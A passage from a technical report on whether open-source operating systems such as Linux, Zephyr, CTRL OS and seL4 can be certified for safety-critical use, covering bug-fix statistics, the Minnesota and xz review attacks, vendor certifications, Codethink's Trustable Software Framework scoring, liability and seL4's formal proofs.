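The team also asked whether fixes become rarer as a version ages, which would suggest that the remaining faults are running out. It first fitted a straight line to the 3.10 series, but the line fell below zero fixes after about the 170th update, so the team switched to a model in which the number declines by a constant percentage. In that model, fixes to version 3.10 fell from about 80 per update at the start to about 34 at the hundredth update. Of eight series between 3.2 and 4.4, five showed a statistically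 significant decline, two showed no clear trend, and the oldest, 3.2, showed an increase.

These trends are less certain than they look. The model assumes that the number of fixes per update varies only as much as independent random events would, so in a series averaging 99 fixes, nearly all updates should contain between about 80 and 120. In the 4.1 series, which had that average, a quarter of the updates contained 48 fixes or fewer and another quarter contained more than 126. When counts vary this much more than the model assumes, the usual significance tests overstate the evidence for a trend.

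A simpler explanation for a decline could also be that fewer people are looking for bugs. The project preferred older kernels because developers found fewer bugs in them over time, but rsc suspected that nobody was looking at old kernels any more. Fix counts alone don't show whether rsc was right. A falling count would be better evidence if the amount of testing had stayed the same, and an integrator who wants to rely on the count would have to show that it had.

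In most of the series that Mc Guire examined, the number of files changed rose almost one for one with the number of bugs fixed, so a typical fix stayed within one file. This is the best support for the process argument, because an engineer could assess such a fix without tracing its effects through the whole kernel. That makes it easier to keep a safety case up to date, although a fault confined to one file can still be dangerous.

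A year later, Mc Guire also reported mixed findings in *Kernel DLC Metrics, Statistic Analysis and Bug-Patterns*. Much of the data pointed to robust and mature code, but problems had appeared in some areas. This evidence makes a SIL 2 argument plausible for selected parts of the kernel. It does not show that the process as a whole delivers SIL 2, because no one has connected the number of bugs to the number of dangerous failures.

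### Two attacks on open review

All these figures concern honest mistakes. Two later episodes tested what happens when a contributor is trying to deceive the reviewers.

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel maintainers a few small patches under false names. Each appeared to fix a minor bug, but the researchers had designed some to introduce a security flaw. They published their findings in 2021 and argued that reviewers could easily miss such patches. They said they had stepped in before any of the flaws reached the kernel.

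Kernel developers were angry that the researchers had experimented on volunteers without asking. A senior maintainer stopped accepting contributions from the university, and developers rechecked several hundred of its earlier patches. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board then reported that maintainers had rejected or ignored all the deliberately faulty patches, and concluded that review had worked.

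The experiment was too small to support that conclusion or the researchers' own. Even if reviewers stop four bad patches out of four, the true share that gets past them could still be about half. The recheck of the university's earlier patches is more informative. Most were correct, but a few dozen that developers had accepted through ordinary review needed repair. These errors appear to have been accidental, and they matter more for functional safety than the staged ones, since an accidental fault in the scheduler can stop a robot from braking just as a planted one can.

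The second episode involved xz, a widely used open-source file compression program that a single volunteer had maintained for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts pressed the tired maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan then gained the right to publish releases and added a backdoor in early 2024 that could have let an attacker take control of many Linux servers. A software engineer discovered the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

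Linux distributors withdrew the affected versions within days, and the original maintainer removed the malicious code. Open-source foundations warned other projects to watch for similar attempts. Many developers took the discovery as proof that openness works, because an outsider had been able to trace a small delay to its cause in the source. Others pointed out that the discovery depended on luck, and called for paid support for lone maintainers and for builds that anyone can reproduce from the public code.

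The kernel is harder to take over than xz because it has many maintainers and far more people watching it. But the way the attacker hid the xz backdoor still affects the process argument, because a reviewer could have read every change to the program's source code without seeing the attack. Part of the backdoor was in files that looked like test data, and the instructions that activated it were in the release package but not in the public repository. An integrator who relies on public review therefore has to build the software from the reviewed source and confirm that nothing else was added.

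If review is the main evidence for the quality of the code, the identity and independence of the reviewers are part of that evidence, and both episodes are relevant to a SIL 2 argument. An assessor might exclude them anyway, because IEC 61508 leaves most protection against deliberate attack to security standards.

### ELISA: shared methods without a certified kernel

The lessons of SIL2LinuxMP led to ELISA, which the Linux Foundation launched in February 2019. *The Linux Foundation Launches ELISA Project Enabling Linux In Safety-Critical Systems* (Olin, 2019) lists Arm, BMW Car IT, KUKA, Linutronix and Toyota as founding members. Three of the five had been in SIL2LinuxMP. Stewart, who works for the foundation, said in the announcement that earlier attempts had lacked the critical mass to establish a widely accepted method.

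ELISA has a narrower mission than SIL2LinuxMP had. Its charter says the mission is to define and maintain a common set of elements, processes and tools that companies can build into Linux-based systems "amenable to safety certification" (quoted in Ahmann, 2026, *WG & SIG Annual Update 2026*). The product's maker must obtain any certificate.

Companies can join ELISA as premier, general or associate members. Ahmann, who works for the car-software company ETAS, chairs the technical steering committee. Working groups do the technical work. Some deal with common problems such as safety architecture, kernel features and engineering process, and others with an industry such as aerospace or cars. All of the groups are open to anyone, including people who don't belong to a member company.

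Companies with an interest in the result lead the groups. ELISA (2026) lists leaders from Red Hat, Codethink, NVIDIA and Boeing. These leaders know the problems first-hand, but the work depends on what their employers will pay for. Ahmann's slides mark several groups as open for new leadership.

As of 2026, ELISA has delivered mainly methods, tools and meetings. Its members are developing the template for kernel requirements and BASIL, a tool that links requirements to code and tests. An aerospace group has taken first steps towards using Linux in flight. Ahmann's list of project-wide achievements for 2025 includes a conference track with kernel developers, two workshops, three online seminars and a public directory of technical material. These efforts address the failures of education and collaboration in SIL2LinuxMP, but they are some way from the aims that Bulwahn and colleagues set out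 in 2018, which included a complete process, previous assessments that companies could reuse, and acceptance by certification authorities in several industries.

Ahmann says that ELISA cannot engineer a company's system to be safe or make sure that the company knows how to apply the methods. He adds that it "cannot relieve you from your responsibilities, legal obligations and liabilities," the same words Bulwahn and colleagues had used in 2018. ELISA could hardly promise more without knowing the product.

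ELISA also refuses to create a separate Linux kernel for safety-critical products. With a separate kernel, the consortium's members could freeze the code, remove what they don't need and document the rest. Ahmann's objection is the process argument, that the evidence for Linux's quality comes from thousands of developers who keep reviewing, testing and repairing the official version. A separate kernel would start from the same code, but a much smaller group with no comparable record would make every later change, and the two versions would increasingly differ.

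The refusal is a problem for product makers, who at some point have to settle on a version to assess. They can limit the drift by using an official stable release and taking its fixes, which Bulwahn and colleagues considered feasible to assess "but not trivial". The more a company changes that release for its own purposes, the less it can rely on the community's record.

Under ISO 26262, a carmaker and its supplier sign a development interface agreement (DIA) that sets out who does which safety work, but kernel developers sign no such agreement. Bulwahn proposed describing the relationship with them in the same terms, in what he called a "Pseudo-DIA", and *Discussion papers related to the Linux Foundation ELISA project* recounts the long email discussion that followed. Such a document can show an assessor what the community does in practice and what work remains for the integrator, but it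 can't oblige kernel developers to continue their part.

### Zephyr: an open project that wants its own certificate

Zephyr, another Linux Foundation project, has taken on certification, which ELISA leaves to product makers. It is a small open-source operating system for devices such as sensors and controllers that have too little memory or computing power for Linux. A week before ELISA's launch, Hibberd (2019), in *Zephyr Project RTOS*, announced a plan to submit Zephyr's core for certification to SIL 3 and ASIL D. Product designers could then download a free operating system that already had a certificate.

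The project first tried to bring a long-term support release, which gets fixes for years, into line with coding rules for safety software. In *Zephyr*, Stewart (2025) explains that this failed because the corrections existed only in that release, so engineers would have had to repeat them for every later one. The project concluded that all improvements had to go into the main development version, and that it needed the maintainers' agreement to the new methods. Unlike a conventional company, Zephyr could not order its programmers to adopt the rules and had to persuade them.

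The Zephyr Project now aims for SIL 3 under IEC 61508 through Route 3S, with the kernel assessed as an element out of context. ISO 26262 is now only an option in its contract with the certification authority, to be used if enough members want it. The project says the scope covers a subset of the kernel and its interfaces, including scheduling, communication between programs and memory management. In the 2019 plan, Hibberd left out hardware drivers, the file system and power management. A product maker who needs such parts for a safety function will have to justify them separately.

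The restricted scope makes the job far smaller than for Linux, but the code still changes quickly. Stewart counts about 2,600 changes a month from 421 contributors, or 3.5 changes an hour. The Zephyr project plans to handle this by keeping three versions of the code. Developers work on the main version, a long-term support release branches off from it, and an "auditable" branch contains only what the certification covers. If someone finds a serious bug after the branches have split, the safety committee and the project's safety architect decide whether the fix goes into the certified code.

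The Zephyr project pays for the certification, and its safety committee decides which parts of Zephyr to spend the money on. Only platinum members (the top tier of member companies), the safety chair, the architect, the functional safety manager and project staff may sit on the committee. A separate working group, open to everyone, writes requirements, links them to code and tests, and extends the tests. Companies outside the top tier can therefore do much of the work but have no vote on which parts of Zephyr to certify or when.

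Use of the evidence is similarly divided. Anyone can read and contribute to the requirements in a public repository, and Stewart invites outsiders to apply the same methods to other parts of Zephyr. The safety committee owns the certification artefacts, which are the documents and records it prepares for the assessor. Stewart does not say on what terms, if any, non-members could use them. This omission matters to a small manufacturer because its own assessor may want to see more than the certificate and the safety manual.

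The Zephyr project has the contract with the certification authority, so its legal entity would presumably hold the certificate. Zephyr would then have an identifiable organisation that has presented it for assessment and maintains the evidence, which Linux lacks. Pappler and Hein, who work on Zephyr's safety effort, expect companies to reuse the safety case in several industries, although each integrator would still have to check it against its own product.

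Zephyr has no certificate yet. Bagnara, Bourjilat and colleagues date the written approval of its concept to 2024. Under Stewart's two-phase plan, this approval covers the strategy, scope, high-level requirements and architecture. By December 2025 the project had finished the first phase and started the second, in which it has to complete the requirements, the safety analysis, the test coverage, and the links between requirements, code and tests. Seven years after the first announcement, inovex's *Zephyr's Roadmap to a Pre-Certified Kernel for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) still described it as on the path to SIL 3.

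Substantial work remains. The Zephyr Project's *Zephyr Safety Overview* sets a target of 100% test coverage for function entry points, statements and branches, with a written justification for any code the tests can't reach. It still lists the exact certification scope as "TBD", and the project's coding rules are not yet binding on contributors. It states that safety should not block the project or limit its growth, but leaves open how to add the new procedures without burdening maintainers.

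SIL2LinuxMP and the Zephyr Project both attracted many companies that wanted a qualified open-source operating system, but had few people to write the evidence needed to qualify it. SIL2LinuxMP had a core team of four, and the minutes of the Zephyr safety working group's meeting on 2 December 2025 list five attendees.

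## Companies that answer for Linux: Elektrobit, Red Hat and Codethink

A company that sells Linux to carmakers can pay people to write the evidence the joint projects lacked, and can take responsibility for the result. Elektrobit, Red Hat and Codethink have each tried this, but they want assessors to approve different things. Elektrobit puts a monitor underneath the kernel and makes the safety claim mainly for the monitor. Red Hat makes the claim for Linux itself, but only for its own builds on named hardware. Codethink wants approval for the way it changes Linux, so that a new version doesn't need a new assessment.

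### A monitor underneath the kernel

Elektrobit's product runs safety programs directly on a version of Ubuntu, the Linux distribution made by its partner Canonical. According to Elektrobit's *EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications*, a monitor in a hypervisor outside Linux intercepts and checks the kernel's actions. The monitor relies on features of modern Arm processors.

These processors give a hypervisor more authority than the kernel that runs above it. Suppose the robot's steering application keeps the robot's position in memory, and a kernel bug is about to let a logging program overwrite it. In a design of this kind, the hypervisor can intercept the kernel's change before it takes effect, and the monitor blocks it because the memory belongs to a safety program. The monitor could also cut power to the drive if the steering application waits too long for the processor.

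The assessor can then concentrate on the monitor, as with the small chip that checks a dashboard. *Linux for Safety Applications*, by emlix, which developed the monitor with Elektrobit, adds that safety programs and ordinary ones can exchange data quickly because they share a chip. Kernel updates should also be cheaper to assess, since a fix to Linux doesn't change the monitor.

The design has two limits. First, the monitor needs a safe state to fall back on, because it can block a wrong action but can't perform one that the kernel has failed to perform. I-Connect007's *Elektrobit, Mobileye Announce Collaboration for Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* describes plans to use the product in Mobileye Drive, a self-driving system. If the kernel failed there, something else would have to stop the car. Second, someone has to show that the monitor catches every kind of kernel error that could endanger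 a safety program, which still requires some analysis of the kernel.

TÜV Nord assessed the concept in early March 2024 against ASIL B and SIL 2, as an element out of context. Flaherty reported in *Functional safety assessment for open source automotive Linux* that the assessment allowed carmakers to use Linux in driver assistance and autonomous vehicles. Elektrobit advertises the product as complying with both levels, but a footnote on its product page calls TÜV Nord's document a "positive technical assessment feasibility report". Such a report is an expert opinion that the approach can work, which is weaker than a certificate for a finished product.

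Later in 2024, TÜV Süd certified the base of the hypervisor to ASIL B, which Elektrobit presented as a step towards full certification of the Linux product. Starting there was sensible because the whole argument depends on the hypervisor, but this certification covers only the base on which the monitor runs.

### Red Hat: one build on named hardware

Red Hat set out in 2021 to offer a Linux for cars that would keep its certificate through updates, and hired exida as the certification body. Red Hat began with the Linux maths library, which is small and about the easiest component to qualify. According to Red Hat, exida certified the library to ASIL B in 2024.

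The next, much harder step came in January 2025, when exida certified mixed criticality, the car industry's term for running ASIL B programs beside QM programs on one chip and one operating system. According to exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025), the certification rests on evidence of "freedom from interference", meaning that a crash or a runaway loop in the music player cannot disturb a safety program. Here the kernel itself keeps the programs apart. SIL2LinuxMP had tried to make a similar claim but ended without a certified system.

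In May 2025 Red Hat announced that exida had certified the whole Red Hat In-Vehicle Operating System to ASIL B, as an element out of context under the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. Red Hat had an advantage over the earlier project because it employs many kernel maintainers, some of whom passed exida's functional safety course, and because it could use ISO/PAS 8926, which it had helped to draft.

The certificate covers only part of the product. Red Hat lists two supported chips, the Renesas R-Car S4 and the Qualcomm SA8775, but marks only the Renesas chip as within the safety scope. The certified parts of the kernel include memory management, scheduling, file systems, networking, timers and the drivers that come with it. Certified components outside the kernel include the program that starts and supervises other programs, a tool for running programs in isolated containers, and some functions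 from the standard C library. Safety programs may use only the certified parts, and a compiler plug-in helps developers keep to the permitted functions. Other programs can use the full Linux package set.

The kernel is version 5.14, which dates from 2021, with many features that Red Hat has copied back from the version 6 series. No upstream developer released this combination. That weakens the argument from the community's record, because the thousands of people who have used and tested each feature mostly did so in a different kernel. Red Hat's policy of making changes in the official kernel first helps with the quality of each change, but it can't show that an old kernel and a newer feature work together, so Red Hat has to test that itself.

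Customers must also build their systems from Red Hat's signed binary packages, which are ready-to-run programs with a digital signature. If a carmaker compiled the same source code on its own, its system would not be certified. The carmaker may add other software if it verifies that software's integrity, but only validated packages may go in the safety-related part.

So the certificate applies only if the customer gives up a freedom that open source normally provides. Red Hat can insist on this because carmakers pay for a subscription and need the certificate. The developer of an open-weight model usually has neither kind of influence over the people who download it.

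### Keeping a certificate through updates

A certificate normally applies to one software configuration on specific hardware, under documented assumptions. According to Red Hat's *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux*, certifying a complex system such as a car's operating system by the usual method takes three to five years, and certifying a small change can take most of another year. If the change fixes a security flaw, attackers can read about the flaw while the fix is being certified.

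Under what Red Hat calls continuous certification, recertification becomes part of the update process. Red Hat would prepare the safety evidence along with each update, and exida would certify the system about as often as software companies normally issue fixes. Cars would receive the update over the air into a second storage partition and could return to the old version if the new one failed to start.

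Each release would still have its own certified configuration, so the method would speed up certification without replacing the ordinary rule. Red Hat describes the fast pace as an aim, and says that reaching it takes significant engineering and may require changes to how companies certify under ISO 26262. The most useful measure of progress would be the number of days between an upstream security fix and a certified release that contains it, but Red Hat's description of the method doesn't give this figure.

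Red Hat is still extending the product. In October 2026 it announced work with Ferrous Systems to let carmakers write safety programs for the product in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors (Red Hat, 2026).

### exida's baseline report on CTRL OS

Codethink, a software company in Manchester, has proposed a bigger change to the usual rule. Its product is CTRL OS (Codethink Trustable Reproducible Linux). In May, Codethink (2025) announced that exida had validated the safety argument for using CTRL OS in systems up to SIL 3 and ASIL D, well above the levels Elektrobit and Red Hat had attempted. However, exida's report, dated 18 April 2025, supports a narrower claim.

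Moore (2025) concludes in *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* that the activities planned for CTRL OS satisfy exida's expectations for a baseline safety case, and that the process meets the relevant requirements at SIL 3. The assessors met Codethink's teams three times between August 2023 and February 2025 and worked mainly from a snapshot of the project's documentation. Moore writes that hardware and software version numbers are not relevant to a baseline assessment of a process. Codethink still has to complete the process and submit a final safety case to make CTRL OS itself suitable for SIL 3.

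CTRL OS claims four safety features, all of them mechanisms for critical programs:

- it schedules them in real time;
- it detects when one uses more processor time than its budget;
- it detects when one misses a deadline;
- it can terminate programs.

In the robot, the scheduler would give the steering application its turn within 100 milliseconds. If the application missed the deadline, CTRL OS would detect this and could end the application. A separate safety monitor, written in Rust, watches the scheduler and regularly signals to a watchdog, a timer that acts when the signals stop. The robot's maker could connect the watchdog to the brake, so the robot would stop even if Linux froze.

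A robot maker could not rely on the four features alone, because the robot also needs protection against other programs overwriting its memory. exida's list of documents includes test specifications for isolation and a guide to confining programs, so Codethink has worked on the problem.

Moore describes three layers of source code review. The upstream maintainers review a change first, then the maintainers of the Freedesktop SDK (a shared collection of basic Linux components), and finally Codethink. The layers probably differ in depth, which weakens them as evidence. A kernel release contains about 13,000 changes, and the two later groups are unlikely to examine each one as closely as the developer who maintains that part of the kernel. Their reviews are more valuable for catching problems that upstream review cannot, such as an altered release package like the one that carried the xz backdoor.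 CTRL OS builds from mirrored source code under version control, which also helps with this.

The assessors reviewed how Codethink plans and runs its tests of CTRL OS and judged this sufficient. They did not assess specific test results or scores.

The relationship between assessor and customer is also a reason to rely on the report's exact wording more than on the announcements. Moore, who wrote the report and was one of its two assessors, said in Codethink's announcement that the company's framework set a new benchmark, and praised Red Hat in much the same way. The assessment plan is titled "Certification and Advisory Services", which suggests that Codethink also bought advice from exida. Companies normally pay for their own certification, and none of this shows that the assessment was lenient.

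### The Trustable Software Framework

The method exida assessed is the Trustable Software Framework, which Codethink published in February 2025 and contributed to the Eclipse Foundation. John Ellis, Codethink's president, traces it to about 2016, when Bosch asked whether open-source software could go into safety-critical products. In RedMonk's *Evidence Over Certificates* (2026), an interview the Eclipse Foundation sponsored, Ellis says Codethink soon decided the harder question was why anyone trusts software at all.

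The framework asks for evidence under six headings, which it calls tenets. Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Trustable Software Framework (TSF)* defines them as follows:

- **Provenance:** where the software comes from, who produced it and what they claim about it.
- **Construction:** how to build, install and run it, and how to know that this was done correctly.
- **Changes:** how to update it without breaking it.
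- **Expectations:** what it must do and must not do.
- **Results:** what it actually does, compared with the expectations.
- **Confidence:** how sure the developers are, given everything above.

Developers write short true-or-false statements under these headings and link each one to the statements that support it. According to Eclipse Foundation's *Methodology*, a statement at the bottom of the structure is evidence if it rests on something concrete, such as a test result or a source file. If nothing supports it, it is an assumption, and the integrator has to make sure it holds. The linked statements form an assurance case, stored in files beside the code.

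Codethink analyses how the system could cause a loss to find out what the software must not do, and then injects faults. Ellis explains that engineers alter the software to make the unwanted event happen, check that the system handles it, and repeat the test automatically with every later change. For the robot, they might make the scheduler run the steering application 200 milliseconds late and check that the watchdog applies the brake. This partly makes up for a missing development history, because engineers can test the defence against a fault without knowing how the fault might arise.

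Each statement also gets a confidence score between 0 and 1. Eclipse Foundation's *The Trustable Score* says that experts should score evidence by the probability that it is true, and should train themselves so that the statements they score at 0.9 turn out true nine times in ten. *Concept*, another description of the scoring, says to multiply the expert's score by the result of any automatic check, and to score unreviewed evidence at zero. Each higher statement's score is the mean of the scores of the statements directly below it.

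Suppose the top statement is that the kernel is fit to run the robot's stopping program. Two statements support it, that the scheduler runs the program on time and that nothing else can overwrite its memory. The evidence, with invented scores, might look like this:

| Evidence | Supports | Expert | Automatic check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The timing tests include heavy loads | On time | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
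| The program meets its deadline in the tests | On time | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| The build has the right memory settings | Memory | 0.95 | none | 0.95 |

The timing statement scores (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65, and the top statement scores (0.65 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.80.

That average looks fairly reassuring because two good results offset the failing deadline test. If all three pieces of evidence have to be true and are independent of each other, the probability that the kernel is fit is 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 34%. In *TSF process feedback*, posted to the framework's mailing list, Jones objects that averaging the scores doesn't give a probability. Two supporting statements at 0.5 each should give 0.25 if both must be true and 0.75 if one is enough, but the framework gives 0.5 either way. A participant whom Jones quotes agrees, but finds the score useful for showing where to look next. Jones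 expects managers to use the single number regardless.

Averaging also makes a statement's effect on the top score depend on how many statements share its branch, whatever the statement's importance. In *TSF process feedback, part 3*, Thursfield, a Codethink engineer who uses the framework on CTRL OS, compares a branch of two statements with a branch of a hundred. If one statement's score falls from 1 to 0, the top score might drop by 0.25 if the statement is in the small branch, but by only 0.005 if it is in the large one. Thursfield advises readers to "be very wary of taking any meaning from the aggregate scores".

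A score can even rise when part of the argument needs review. When a statement changes, the framework marks its links as suspect until someone reviews them, and *Concept* leaves suspect links out of the average. If a developer edits the statement about the failing deadline test, the timing score rises from 0.65 to 0.90 and the top score from 0.80 to about 0.93. The Eclipse Foundation warns that the scoring is still work in progress. A scheme that took account of which statements are indispensable would avoid much of this problem. Until then, an assessor would do better to read the individual evidence than the overall score.

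The suspect marks are probably the framework's most useful feature, because they help keep evidence current as the code changes. In Thursfield's example, one statement is that Codethink keeps its own copy of every input to the build. When another team edits the list of copies, the tool marks the statement as suspect and an engineer checks it, which can reveal that someone accidentally deleted a copy the project still needs. For now, the tool marks statements only when someone runs it. Codethink says that a safety expert must also sign off on safety-related changes in CTRL OS.

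In October 2025 Codethink (2025) announced that exida had assessed the framework itself and found that it meets, and in many cases exceeds, what IEC 61508 expects of software development at SIL 3. That assessment covered only the method, which organisations still have to apply well. CTRL OS has not yet passed the equivalent assessment. In March 2026 Codethink said it would release its mapping between the framework and IEC 61508 to the Eclipse project once CTRL OS had been successfully assessed, and in August Ellis still described the system as having a baseline assessment. Customers are including it in their plans anyway. Codethink, Arm and the carmaker JLR are using CTRL OS in research, funded by a UK government grant, for JLR's next electric vehicles.

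### Certifying how the software changes

The most radical point in the baseline report is that modified versions of CTRL OS don't need reassessment if they follow Codethink's modification process, because exida has audited that process. exida will check on these versions in later surveillance audits. ISO/PAS 8926 and the proven-in-use rules both tie acceptance to a specific version, while here exida accepts the process used to produce new ones.

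Approving a process suits open-source software much better than approving a single version, since a version of Linux that stops getting updates soon becomes insecure. But it requires different evidence. The assessor needs to know how often the process lets a dangerous change through, rather than whether one version is good enough.

A rough calculation shows how reliable the process must be. Suppose a company follows every kernel release, and 9% of the 13,000 changes in each affect its configuration, the share that Mc Guire's team found for bug fixes in a minimal build. The company then has about 1,170 relevant changes to handle every 63 days. If the process misses a dangerous fault in one relevant change out of 10,000, a new dangerous fault enters the product about every 18 months. To show with 95% confidence that the process is at least that good, the company would have to process about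 30,000 relevant changes without missing a dangerous fault, which would take more than four years.

A company can reduce the number of changes by following a stable series that receives only fixes. It can also add a watchdog that safely stops the machine after most faults. If the watchdog is good enough, an imperfect change process may be acceptable. But the company then has to show the assessor that the watchdog works, which requires the test results that exida did not assess in the baseline report.

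### What does "Linux to SIL 3" assert?

Sherwood, Codethink's chairman, posted the baseline report to a mailing list for safety engineers and asked for comments. Peter Ladkin, a system safety specialist, replied that he could not tell what it claimed. Ladkin (2025), in *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, set out the objection in six premises:

1. Safety functions have SILs, and software on its own does not.
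2. A safety function makes the risk of some operation acceptable when it would otherwise be unacceptable.
3. The SIL sets how reliable that function has to be, as a permitted rate of failure.
4. Software alone can't hurt anyone, except perhaps by overheating its processor, so the standard gives it a systematic capability instead. Software that is essential to a SIL 3 function needs systematic capability 3.
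5. Safety functions belong to specific systems. The standard therefore has no way of giving a SIL to a generic operation, or a systematic capability to generic software.
6. CTRL OS is generic software and is not attached to any such system.

So there is no safety function from which CTRL OS could inherit a level. For the robot, "SIL 2" means that the stopping function has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. Ladkin argues that "SIL 3" for Linux alone doesn't specify what has to work, how often it may fail or who gets hurt if it fails.

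Sherwood (2025) answered that companies working with ISO 26262 do certify software on its own, as an element out of context, and that others then combine two "ASIL B" elements and call the result "ASIL D". He also said that, as he understood it, exida regarded CTRL OS as a safety mechanism with very high diagnostic coverage.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a mechanism detects. If the steering application missed its deadline once in 10,000 hours and CTRL OS caught 99% of the misses in time, one miss per million hours would go undetected, which is right at the limit for SIL 2. A claim this definite needs a list of the failures, a percentage and a reaction time, and the baseline report contains none of them.

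Combining two ASIL B elements is also harder than Sherwood made it sound. ISO 26262 lets a carmaker split an ASIL D requirement between two ASIL B elements only if they are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same kernel would not qualify, because a bug that stops one would probably stop the other.

Ladkin called much of this practice incoherent. He argued that a company building CTRL OS into a safety function would have to show its own assessor that the development followed IEC 61508-3, and provide more than 50 documents that he says the standard requires. He doubted that Codethink had many of them. Sherwood disputed this account, said Codethink would help customers satisfy their assessors, and argued that defensible safety should take precedence over "blind compliance". Ladkin's demand describes Route 1S, but Codethink could instead use Route 3S, which accepts evidence written after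 development. Route 3S still requires most of the same content, so Ladkin's objection about missing documents partly applies there too.

The premise that generic software cannot have a systematic capability is the weakest of the six. IEC 61508 defines systematic capability for a specified function of an element, provided that the integrator follows the element's safety manual. That function need not be a complete safety function, so a supplier can claim that a kernel starts the most urgent program within one millisecond, on a named processor with listed drivers, and that the work behind this claim met the requirements for SIL 3. An assessor can determine whether the claim is true, although it does not establish that any robot is safe.

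The element out of context therefore answers Ladkin's general objection, as long as the supplier states the function and its conditions. Red Hat names a kernel, a chip and a certified set of functions, and gives customers the assumptions of use. The baseline report on CTRL OS lists four functions but no hardware, versions or time limits, so the objection largely holds for that report. Exida's approval is better described as approval of a plan that should produce SIL 3 evidence for four timing and control functions if Codethink carries it out.

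Jones linked to several other exida assessments, including one for a flowmeter, and called them similarly impenetrable. Ladkin disagreed. Those documents name a device and the safety requirements it suits, which he thought was exactly what such an assessment should do.

Thomas (2025) asked whether most of an operating system's assessment could be reused for a different safety function, which is the practical question for open-source software. Ladkin replied, "Ideally yes." Engineers could divide the permitted failure rate among the hardware, the application and the operating system. At SIL 3, a continuously operating function must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. If the hardware and the application together account for nine-tenths of that rate, the operating system may cause at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Another product could rely on the same assessment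 if it allows its operating system at least this failure rate and uses it under the same conditions.

Nobody can show that an operating system meets such a figure. The proven-in-use calculation would require 300 million hours without a failure. Ladkin says an assessor can state only what the developers did and that, in current opinion, such work makes software more dependable. Most of the historical evidence for that opinion is missing. This is a problem for conventional software too, and it weakens the case for holding open-source projects to one particular development process. It weakens Codethink's case just as much, because approval of a process counts only as far as there is evidence that the process produces dependable software.

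### Who is liable if it fails

A certificate does not make the certification body responsible for the product. Moore's report opens by stating that its authors give no warranty and are not liable for incidental or consequential damages from applying it. At the end, exida accepts "no liability whatsoever" for the use of its failure rates or for the correctness of the standards behind its calculations. The report contains no failure rates, so this disclaimer is presumably standard text. Ellis says safety certificates attest that a company followed a process and never use the word "safe".

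The supplier's responsibility depends mostly on its contract with the customer. Elektrobit advertises the most responsibility. Its engineers describe its commercial Linux as coming with liability included, and it offers 15 years of maintenance. This offer doesn't extend to the free version of its safety product, which Elektrobit restricts to prototypes. Red Hat's subscription includes support and what it calls standard commercial terms, such as a warranty and an indemnity for intellectual property. The indemnity protects a carmaker if someone claims that Linux infringes a patent, but it doesn't cover the costs of a crash.

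exida's report names Codethink as the developer and manufacturer of CTRL OS, so there is at least a company to hold to its promises. Sherwood's promise to help customers satisfy their assessors is an offer of support, however, and not an acceptance of liability for accidents.

In all three cases the carmaker has to show that the complete vehicle is safe and that it has followed the supplier's assumptions of use. If the carmaker loads an unapproved device driver and the brakes respond late, the supplier can cite the safety manual. If the carmaker followed every assumption and the kernel still failed, it can pursue a claim against the supplier under their contract, which it could not do if it had taken the kernel from the public repository. How much it could recover depends on the contract and product liability law.

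## Open components with exact specifications: seL4 and Ferrocene

Two open-source components, seL4 and Ferrocene, depend less on evidence about how they were developed, because their developers specified what the software should do precisely enough to check it directly. seL4 is an operating-system kernel that comes with a mathematical proof. Ferrocene is a version of the compiler for the Rust programming language, and it relies on a specification and a large set of tests.

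### What the seL4 proof establishes

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only the work that needs full control of the processor, such as keeping programs apart and passing messages between them. File systems, networking and device drivers run on top of it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code. Heiser's group at UNSW Sydney created the kernel.

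Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a specification. The specification of seL4 covers every request that a program can make of the kernel and lists the permitted results. For example, when a program requests access to a page of memory, a specification might require the kernel to make the page accessible and change nothing else if the program holds the right permission, and otherwise to return an error and change nothing. The central theorem, called functional correctness, is that the kernel's code can produce only behaviours that the specification permits. The theorem covers all possible requests, including those that no test has tried.

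seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes further theorems that build on this one. For some processors, an automatic tool proves that the machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that the specification itself prevents a program from changing another program's data, interfering with its resources or reading its secrets without authorisation.

In the robot, the integrity proof covers the protection of the steering application's memory. For the application's timing, the relevant version of seL4 controls how much time each program gets. Engineers completed a correctness proof for that version in 2026, so far only on RISC-V processors. Heiser's group has also calculated the longest time kernel operations can take on some RISC-V chips. The proofs cover only single-core configurations.

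The original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof text for 8,500 lines of C, and the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser says this was no more expensive than conventional development of highly critical software, which comes with no guarantee. But the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A kernel such as Linux is about a thousand times larger. If its specification were also a thousand times larger, the proof would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Splitting the kernel into a thousand independent modules would reduce that to 11,000 person-years, but Heiser calls such savings highly optimistic, and Linux has no such specification to start from. AI may reduce the effort. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems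 in a benchmark drawn from seL4.

According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in seL4's verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. At the common rate of one to three bugs per thousand lines, 10,000 lines of code would contain 10 to 30 bugs.

### Faults outside the proof

A proof holds only if its assumptions do. seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those for seL4:

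- about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of boot code bring the kernel into a valid starting state;
- the hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it;
- the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly;
- devices that can write to memory directly, such as network cards, don't overwrite the kernel.

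The proof that secrets don't leak also leaves out timing, so a program might still infer something from how long an operation takes.

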